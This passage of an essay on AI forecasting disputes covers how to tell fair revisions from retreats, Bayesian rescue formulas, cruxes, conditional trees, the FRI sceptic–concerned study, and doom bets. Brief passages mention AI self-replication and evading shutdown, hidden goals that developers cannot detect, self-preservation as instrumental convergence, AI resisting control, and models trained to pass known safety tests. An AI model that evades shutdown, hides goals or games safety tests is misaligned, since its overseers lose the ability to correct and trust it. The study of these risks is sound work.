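Most of this is consistent with what Marcus said before the proof. His bet with Brundage, agreed two years earlier, already required AI to make scientific discoveries with "little or no human involvement", so he didn't invent that requirement to exclude Alpöge. His prediction about verifiable methods was also on record, and it has held up. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software. Marcus also said that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge credits Claude with a central idea and says it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Finally, Marcus called the proof inelegant at 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,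 reports that Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

Others changed the terms more openly. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, a standard that 17 million lines of code do not meet. This is monster-barring, but they say what they are doing, and philosophers made similar objections to the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. Their definition also leaves them open to refutation, because if mathematicians extract a readable argument from the code, that argument will meet the definition too.

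Häggström describes a less careful reply from a fellow researcher, who told him within a week that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Very few people have come up with such a question either. Häggström doesn't report what this researcher had demanded before November, so readers can't tell whether the demand was new.

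The August essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* made the bolder claim that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The autumn's results make that claim very hard to defend, though the amount of guidance Claude received could still support it.

Marcus and Yudkowsky reach different conclusions, but both expect AI to do best where people can check its answers. Marcus thinks this requires formal proof, which few fields allow, while Yudkowsky thinks any definite test will do. AI research meets Yudkowsky's condition but not Marcus's, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works but can't prove it in Lean. The table lists possible ways to test their views, and the others', by the end of 2027. Häggström set his own deadline, "within months", but the others did not set the deadlines listed for them.

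| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: the methods extend to anything people can test | AI makes comparable leaps in AI research | The leaps stay within mathematics and formally checked code |
| Häggström: AI will be able to start improving itself within months | An AI designs and trains a better successor with little help | No AI has done so |
| Snider: AI is trustworthy enough to do safety research | Other researchers confirm important safety findings made by AI | The findings fail, or logs reveal serious misconduct |
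| Marcus: the success depends on formal checking | Progress elsewhere stays much slower | AI makes comparable leaps where nobody can check the answer formally |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will also test the sceptics' claim that language models only recombine known techniques. In March, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Once mathematicians understand the proof, they will be able to say which of these it contains, and perhaps whether Alpöge or Claude supplied it. Sceptics could call a new connection recombination, so they should say now whether they would count one as original.

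## Telling a fair revision from a retreat

A sceptic who calls the central idea of the Riemann proof mere recombination might be defending a sound view or revising it until no evidence could count against it. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that a view's defenders deserve more patience when the view has a better track record.

### Money in the bank

In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl (1990) used the term "Lakatosian defence" for keeping a theory's core and blaming something else for a failed prediction. He classified the things people can blame, and people who argue about AI have used several of his categories. Barnett blamed a measuring instrument when he decided the MATH benchmark was easier than he had thought. The AI 2027 team assumes that other things stay equal, since its newer dates hold only if nobody slows AI down. Kapoor and Narayanan questioned how Google had run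 its operating-system experiment.

Meehl had only "friendly advice" about which of these to blame, but he was stricter about whether to defend a theory at all. A theory deserves defending if it has "money in the bank", meaning a record of correct predictions that would have been very unlikely if the theory were false. If a weather theory predicts rain next April, a rainy April adds almost nothing to that record. Correctly predicting which five days will be rainy adds a lot, and correctly predicting the rainfall on each day as well adds more. Near misses count too, and Meehl judged their size against the range of results that people could reasonably have expected.

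By this measure, AI 2027's forecasts for its first year had mixed results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified could have risen by up to 28 points, and the forecast missed by 10.5, more than a third of that range. A prediction of no change would have missed by only 2.5. The forecast of OpenAI's revenue was about 10% too low, which counts as a near miss because a young company's revenue can stall or triple in a year.

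Meehl also warned against gerrymandering, which means using an assumption to explain one failure and ignoring it everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's good behaviour in one persona reveals little about the machinery underneath. If so, Grok's outburst as "MechaHitler" reveals little about it either. They can still cite the outburst to show that developers lack control, but not to show the AI's underlying goals.

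### What a rescue costs

Meehl's advice doesn't say how much belief a failed prediction should cost. The philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to work this out in 1979, and Michael Strevens later derived a simple formula, which Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains. Let C be the core claim, A the auxiliary assumption and F the failure of the prediction. If F is impossible when C and A are both true, and equally likely in every other case, then

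P(C | F) = P(C) × [1 − P(A | C)] / [1 − P(A | C) × P(C)]

Suppose someone gives the core a 70% chance of being true and an independent auxiliary a 50% chance. Before the test, there is a 35% chance that both are true, a 35% chance that only the core is, a 15% chance that only the auxiliary is, and a 15% chance that neither is. The failed test rules out the first case, and the other three total 65%. The core is true in 35 of those 65 points, so its probability falls from 70% to 54%. The auxiliary is true in 15 of them, so its probability falls from 50% to 23%.

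If the defender brings in a new auxiliary at 50% and the next prediction fails too, the core falls to 37%. A third failure takes it to 23%. Each failure halves the odds on the core, from 7:3 to 7:6, then 7:12, then 7:24. The defender can keep the core each time without contradiction, but by the third failure should think it is probably false. A retreat is a rescue in which the defender doesn't lower their confidence in the core.

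How much a failed prediction lowers confidence in the core claim depends on how much the defender trusted the auxiliary assumption. If the defender was 90% confident in the auxiliary, a single failure would have cut confidence in the core claim from 70% to 19%. If the defender was only 10% confident, it would have cut it to 68%. A defender therefore has a reason to say afterwards, "I never put much weight on that benchmark", and the only protection against this is to record confidence in the auxiliaries beforehand.

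One failure may barely weaken a strong belief. If a core belief starts at 95% and an auxiliary assumption at 20%, the core belief falls only to 94%, and Gershman concludes that people who resist contrary evidence may be reasoning correctly. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano remarked that worldviews don't "usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined". Ten such failures, however, would lower the core belief from 95% to 67%.

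A rescue can also add more confidence than the theory had lost. Suppose an astronomer whose confidence in Newton's theory has fallen to 54% proposes an unseen planet and says where to look. The astronomer thinks observers have a 50% chance of finding a planet there if the theory is true, and a 1% chance of finding one by luck if it is false. If they find it, confidence in the theory rises to 98%. If they don't, it falls to 37%.

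How much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory also depends on whether a serious rival would have predicted the result. Dorling's example was a mismatch between the Moon's observed acceleration and the value astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), he gave the theory a starting probability of 90% and gave 60% to the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. The simple formula would lower these to 78% and 13%. In Dorling's fuller calculation, the theory's probability barely fell, because he thought no serious rival would have led anyone to expect the observed value.

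In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo objects that such calculations don't show which assumption is at fault, and that scientists find this out by testing the auxiliaries separately. She is right that the calculations can't replace a test, but they can still expose people who blame an auxiliary and then believe in the core as firmly as before.

When someone changes a definition, it is harder to see that they should also lower their confidence in the original claim. Suppose a person is 70% sure that AI will cause mass unemployment and, after a few years of weak evidence, claims only that AI will hurt young office workers. They could reasonably be 90% sure of the new claim because it is much narrower, but they should now be less than 70% sure of the old one. They are retreating if they keep talking about "AI taking jobs" with a level of confidence that is justified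 only for the narrow claim.

### Five questions

These ideas suggest five questions to ask about any change to a claim:

1. Was the old wording clear?
2. Does the person admit the change?
3. Did their confidence in the old claim fall?
4. Does the new version forbid something new?
5. Would they allow an opponent the same move?

Many changes fall between a fair revision and a retreat, such as when someone openly admits the change but offers no new test. If the old wording was unclear, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the meaning changed.

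Clear wording leaves little to argue about. Christiano's terms for the olympiad bet included the contest's own time limits. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher who announced OpenAI's result. The researcher reported matching conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access.

Few people publish a probability both before and after an event, so observers often have to judge by actions, such as paying a bet or moving a date. Sometimes no change is the right response. Christiano had said in 2022 that a bronze or silver medal wouldn't change his views, so keeping them when AI reached silver standard in 2024 would not have been a retreat. People can also revise too much. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the price on a prediction market for a solution to P versus NP before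 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50% within a week. He thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

The question about opponents helps identify exemptions that seem reasonable only from one side. The AI 2027 team's newer dates and Narayanan and Kapoor's refutation condition both exempt cases where a government intervenes, so anyone who accepts one exemption should accept the other.

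### The seven cases compared

Most of the cases involve several claims. The table takes from each the one that offers the most to judge.

| Claim | What would refute it | Logical form | Set beforehand? | What happened | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI won't cause a lasting slump (Flight) | Five developments, including automation of nearly all labour | All-of | Yes | No such slump yet | Nothing since, but his note gives three versions of the condition | Too early to judge |
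| Extremely dangerous AI is unlikely within a few years (Barnett and Besiroglu) | Two of seven milestones | k-of-n | Yes | AI met enough of them | Barnett called one test easy, paid up and moved his forecasts earlier | Fair revision, though he declined a bet that would have tested his explanation |
| AI will soon outdo radiologists, so stop training them (Hinton) | Radiologists still in demand after five to ten years | Single outcome | Only the dates | Record numbers of training places | He admitted the timing was wrong and narrowed the claim to reading images | Partly fair, with no new date or number |
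| Specifying human values is hard (MIRI) | Never stated | None | No | GPT-4 judged everyday outcomes about as well as ordinary people | MIRI gave specification less weight | Partial retreat on emphasis; too ambiguous to judge on the standard required |
| Superintelligence would kill everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A superintelligence that leaves people alive | Single outcome | Implied by the claim | Present AI behaves mostly well and sometimes badly | Nothing in the core; auxiliaries explain the good behaviour | No retreat shown, but no price named |
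| Automated AI research will soon lead to superintelligence (AI 2027 team) | Many dated predictions, but no overall condition | List graded item by item | Yes | In 2025, AI advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace | The team moved its dates, then excluded deliberate slowdowns | Fair revision, but "slowdown" needs a definition |
| AI probably won't win olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano) | A gold medal | Single outcome | Yes, with probabilities | Gold in July 2025 | He conceded | No rescue attempted |

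The harshest verdict here, "partial retreat", applies to the importance of specification, not to MIRI's distinction between understanding and caring. A reader who finds the older texts vague about how important specification was could fairly answer "no" to the question about clear wording and withhold judgement.

Hinton's row shows how a person can pay for one part of a claim, in his case the date, and not another.

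Several other claims have deadlines that haven't arrived: the end of 2027 for Marcus's bet with Brundage, 2030 for Amodei's warning, and about 2035 for Narayanan and Kapoor. For others, such as the early warnings about the Riemann hypothesis, the record is too thin and will probably stay that way.

### Does one camp retreat more?

Four of the claims in the table come from people who expected more from AI than their opponents did, and three from people who expected less. Seven claims are far too few to compare the camps. Even if every claimant had the same 50% chance of retreating, the two groups' rates of retreat would differ 63 times out of 64. The cases are also famous disputes, not a random sample of what either camp has said.

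The camps tend to defend their claims differently because they make different kinds of claim. Sceptics often say that AI can't do something. One success refutes this, so a sceptic who wants to keep the claim has to redefine the task, for example by asking for "genuine" creativity. People who expect dramatic change predict that something will happen. No single observation can refute that before the deadline, so they can postpone the date or say that present systems aren't yet the kind they meant.

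The sceptics' moves are therefore easier to notice while AI is improving quickly, since every new success forces some of them to concede or redefine their terms. If progress stalled for five years, the forecasters of rapid change would have to explain themselves instead, and they might look just as evasive. A count of retreats made in late 2026 would mostly measure which camp's predictions had fared worse that year.

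Whether people admitted a miss was linked less to their camp than to whether they had written down a number and agreed on how to settle the question. Barnett, Christiano and the AI 2027 team all did so, and all admitted their misses. Arguments over what someone had meant were worst where nobody had done this, as with human values and doom. This doesn't prove that numbers make people honest, because honest people may be more willing to give them.

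### Jobs, takeoff and doom

Claims about jobs have the best data but make the weakest predictions. Economists can check employment every month, but many forecasters predict only that workers exposed to AI will do worse than others. Meehl thought confirming such predictions gave a theory very little support, because in the social sciences almost everything correlates with almost everything else, which he called the "crud factor". With thousands of respondents, all but 43 of the 550 items in a well-known personality test showed a significant difference between men and women, though most of the items had nothing to do with sex. Exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways, so some gap would probably have appeared without AI. Forecasters take a real risk if they predict the gap's size, but if they predict only its direction, they can usually find a measure that supports them. The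 typical retreat is to switch from jobs to wages or from unemployment to hiring.

Takeoff forecasts give dates and quantities, so even near misses can add to a track record. People tend to retreat from them by changing a baseline or a qualifying word. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, report that Narayanan and Kapoor might still find their framework helpful if strong AGI came by "a more gradual route". They don't say how gradual the route must be, so two people could watch the same decade and disagree about whether the framework still held.

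Claims about doom have almost no track record of their own, because they are mainly about systems that don't exist. Supporters can point to successful predictions about how capable AI would become, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit for those. But a successful prediction supports only the part of a theory it came from, so Yudkowsky's better forecast about the olympiad is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would care about people.

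By Meehl's standard, neither the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone nor the claim that developers will fix each problem in time has yet earned a long defence. Either could still be true, since even a good theory has no record when it is new. But when models misbehave less than Yudkowsky and Soares expected, or more than Barnett and colleagues did, neither side can cite past successes as a reason to blame an auxiliary assumption instead of its main claim. A side that rescues its claim this way has to hold it with less confidence, and so far neither has said how much less.

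## How to state a crux and keep to it

People can agree in advance what would change each of their minds, and by how much. This can help them avoid explaining away contrary evidence while staying just as confident. There are several methods for reaching such an agreement, and researchers have tried one at length with people who disagree about AI doom.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, teaches a method called double crux. Suppose Ana thinks AI will probably cause a disaster and Ben thinks it probably won't. They first make the disagreement specific by fixing a date and saying what counts as a disaster. Each then lists the claims that their own opinion depends on, and they look for one that Ana believes, Ben doubts, and both treat as decisive. To check it, each imagines learning that they were wrong about it. The claim is a crux only if both would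 then change their opinion about disaster. If so, they investigate the claim, or repeat the process to find a crux for their disagreement about it.

Suppose they settle on the claim that developers will be unable to detect an AI's hidden goals. Both put the chance of disaster at 80% if this is true and 10% if it is false. Ana is 90% sure it is true, so her overall estimate is 73%. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance it is true, so his estimate is 17%. Finding out whether the claim is true would close the whole 56-point gap between them.

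Support for the method comes mostly from people who teach and use it, not from controlled trials. The method works only if the two people's reasons overlap.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has developed a more numerical method called conditional trees. Forecasters start from a question that nobody can settle soon, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Experts suggest events that might happen by 2030, and forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how likely catastrophe would be with and without it. The most informative event becomes the first fork in the tree. The forecasters then look for the most informative event of the next period, first assuming that the earlier event happened and then assuming that it didn't.

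To measure how informative an event is, let p be the chance of catastrophe, c the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ the chances of catastrophe with and without it. The value of learning whether the event happens is

H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). H measures uncertainty, so it is zero when x is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a hypothetical forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. By the formula, learning whether it happened would be worth only about 2% as much to her as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Few of the real questions in the study scored higher.

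### Twenty-two forecasters

That study was an adversarial collaboration, a term that *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* traces to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes it as scientists with opposing views designing decisive tests together. Each side shows it can describe the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree on what data would change each side's view, often with a neutral umpire. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports one that compared three rival hypotheses about political ideology and rigid beliefs, using 6,181 participants and preregistered plans.

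FRI recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides met by video every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

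At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI, not to their opponents' arguments.

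The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four questions. The table shows how much the median member of each group would learn from some of the best cruxes, as a share of what they would learn from the final answer.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
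| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The question about evaluators was expected to narrow the gap most, but only by 5.35% for a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The narrowing would come mainly from evaluators not finding these abilities, in which case the concerned person's estimate would fall from 22.9% to 19.4%. If evaluators did find them, that estimate would rise to 30.5% and the gap would widen. The sceptic's estimate would stay near 0.2% either way. The question about alignment researchers was expected to push the groups further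 apart. If those researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, much closer to the sceptics' median. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned group's median would rise to about 32% while the sceptics' stayed the same.

Some popular signs proved worthless as cruxes. Economic growth of 4% a year in the United States would not have changed the median member's estimate in either group. The two groups gave AI a 10% and a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and said that this would hardly affect their estimates. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such problems and 23.75% if it didn't, so the group treated success as very slightly reassuring. Evidently, not all worried people shared Yudkowsky's reading of the Riemann proof as a long-standing alarm.

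People who disagree a lot can still have one question that would do much to unite them, as Ana and Ben do, and as a similar imaginary pair does in the full report. In their summary of the study, the researchers suggest that such a question probably doesn't exist, because people who had one would already disagree less, but that doesn't follow. Sceptics at 0.1% can't consistently expect a large rise in their estimate, which does limit how much a question can be expected to move them. But the main obstacle in this study was that the two groups were uncertain about different things.

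The two groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing. The ranking of most questions is uncertain because there were only 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed. But a lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the groups didn't converge.

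### Later panels and surveys

FRI now surveys a much larger group every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts would therefore still be unsure even if they all agreed with each other.

The panel also shows how far people change their views in response to events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave, nine months apart, when asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. But people who agree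 about AI's importance can still disagree about doom.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel for conditional forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Suppose an expert with those forecasts gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance. By the formula for a conditional tree, learning which kind of progress occurs would be worth about 8% as much as learning whether the catastrophe happens, which is more than any question in the table above.

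AI may soon make such forecasts easy to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which AI models give weekly updates to their estimates of catastrophic risk, including conditional estimates. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but it lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

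Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a tool that people can switch off, and in the other, it is an agent that may resist control. Over three quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

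Field suggests teaching the concepts better. That may help, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and only about one in ten of those invited answered the survey. FRI's sceptics are a stronger test of whether understanding the arguments changes people's minds, because they read the arguments, could summarise them well, and still hardly changed their minds.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction and jobs, the guests differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. On AI companionship, values and definitions mattered much more. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs about extinction contradicted each other, but only 37% of the pairs about jobs did. Someone who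 says AI will raise wages on average and someone who says it will hurt young programmers could both be right, so they should check whether they disagree before looking for a crux.

### Betting on the end of the world

Bets give people a reason to be careful about wording and odds, but an ordinary bet fails when one outcome is extinction, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. The optimist can solve this by paying in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

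Suppose the optimist pays X now and the pessimist returns Y after T years if humanity survives. If r is the yearly interest rate after inflation and p the chance of doom before the deadline, the pessimist comes out ahead on average when

(1 − p) × Y < X × (1 + r)ᵀ

At 2% interest, Caplan's $100 would grow to about $129 over 13 years. The bet therefore suits a pessimist who puts the probability of doom by 2030 above 35% and an optimist who puts it below that.

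The workaround has limits. The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay the money, and the pessimist gains only by spending it before the deadline. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank on similar terms doesn't need the bet. Someone who expects doom in 2035 would also lose a bet about 2030 without being wrong. For most people, betting on earlier signs is more practical.

### Eight norms

These methods and the earlier cases suggest some working rules.

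1. Write the condition before the evidence arrives. Otherwise, people can choose a test that they already know they have passed. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of heart treatments. Of those published before 2000, 17 out of 30 found a benefit, against 2 out of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things had changed too, but the drop is striking.

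2. Fix the definitions and the date. FRI's panel gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. As the Forecasting Research Institute explains, this didn't count, because the models were already out. The ruling may seem pedantic, but the wording came before the event.

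3. Name a data source, and a judge whom both sides accept. One question in the 2023 study was whether alignment would have a theoretical solution by 2030, according to experts chosen by the concerned group. A yes would have cut that group's median estimate of catastrophe to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. Sometimes no statistic will do. METR (2025) reports a survey about the pace of AI progress that relied on the verdict of an imaginary expert panel, because no single benchmark allowed a faithful comparison. Real, named judges would be better.

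4. Say how far partial fulfilment would move you. Evidence usually arrives mixed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, so they can't say what their participants would think if three alarming things happened together.

5. Prefer a k-of-n condition to an all-of condition, unless every item is necessary. A strict list misses most false claims. One question in the 2023 study required AI to write five published academic reviews and also five hit apps. The answer would have moved neither group's median. The subject may be partly to blame, but AI could also have succeeded completely at one half without meeting the condition.

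6. Give the probability of the sign under your view and under your rival's. A sign that both expect equally can't favour either, and one that both think almost impossible will probably never settle anything. Two AI disasters with a rising death toll would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave such disasters only about a 0.25% chance. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts. Group forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

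7. Log every revision, with its date and reason. FRI once asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, then reported the answers as probabilities, which they aren't. After a critic pointed this out, FRI corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The AI 2027 team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists changes to its model along with its new dates, so readers can tell new evidence from a new formula.

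8. Accept the form you demand of others. In the 2023 study, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If both sides wait for their own experts to move first, neither will.

### The slump conditions, rewritten

Frank Flight's five conditions for an AI-driven slump can serve as an example. His claim first needs a date and a definition. With a date, the claim is that replacing workers with AI will not push the United States into a lasting slump that begins before 2031. A slump is lasting if real GDP stays below its earlier peak for at least two years. Every threshold and probability below is illustrative, and neither Flight nor Citrini has agreed to any of them.

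| Flight's condition | Sign to look for by the end of 2028 | Chance if a slump is coming | Chance if it isn't | If the sign occurs | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption speeds up | 30% of workers use AI daily at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 for a slump | 3 to 1 against |
| AI replaces nearly all labour | Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI falls 10% relative to the least exposed fifth (Current Population Survey) | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for | 2.25 to 1 against |
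| No fiscal response | Real wage income falls over a year, and extra benefits replace less than half of the loss (national accounts) | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for | 2.25 to 1 against |
| Investment absorbs little | Real consumer spending falls over a year, and extra investment makes up less than half of the fall (national accounts) | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for | 2.25 to 1 against |
| Computing grows without constraint | The price of having AI do a fixed set of office tasks falls by three quarters from its 2026 level (a price list kept by the judge) | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 for | 2 to 1 against |

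The test is met if the employment sign and at least two others occur. The employment sign is required because the claim is about AI replacing workers, and an ordinary recession could lower wages and spending without AI. An economist both sides accept would rule in mid-2029 using the figures published by then, and later revisions would not change the ruling.

If the signs are independent, the chance of meeting the test is 55% if a slump is coming and 3.4% if one isn't. Meeting it therefore favors a slump by about 16 to 1, and failing it favors no slump by about 2.2 to 1. Someone who starts out 80% sure there will be no slump should drop to 20% if the test is met and rise to 90% if it isn't. If the test required all five signs, a coming slump would meet it only 14% of the time, and failure would raise the same person's confidence only to 82%.

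People can also use the ratios to update on partial results. If only the adoption and employment signs occur, multiplying all five ratios gives about 1.2 to 1 for a slump, and confidence falls from 80% to 77%. But wages and spending tend to fall together, so this counts the absence of a recession twice. If wages and spending always fell together, the correct ratio would be about 2.7 to 1 and confidence would fall to 60%. The ratio for meeting the full test would still be about 16 to 1. People who agree on a pass mark can therefore be vaguer about how the signs are linked than people who want to update on every detail.

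Flight and Citrini would probably fill in the probabilities differently. If they disagreed most about, for example, whether government benefits would keep up with falling wages, they would have found a crux before any data came in.

### Problems with public tests

Once people know that a figure will decide an argument, someone may try to influence it. A company can train its models for a known safety test, and a forecaster can exploit loopholes in the wording. Alexander complains that this happens constantly in prediction markets. Using figures that officials collect for other purposes helps, as does publishing a pass mark while keeping the test questions secret. In the slump example, AI companies directly control only the price of AI work, and that sign would be the weakest evidence if it occurred.

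Some true claims produce no early evidence, and what happens by 2030 may reveal little about 2100. People who make such a claim can say that they expect no early evidence, but then they can't count today's incidents as support. They should also name other things that would change their minds, such as a flaw in one step of the argument.

Candour can also put a writer at a disadvantage. Field says that online debate about existential risk has become tribal, with name-calling on both sides. Someone who writes "I would drop from 80% to 20% if these three things happened" gives opponents a quotation to use as soon as one of the three happens, a risk that a vaguer rival avoids. Rosenberg and colleagues protected their participants with aliases. Public figures can't easily use aliases, but two opponents could send their conditions to a third party who publishes both at once, so that neither has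 to go first. As Koçak and colleagues point out, undecided people can still learn what the dispute depends on, even if the opponents never persuade each other.
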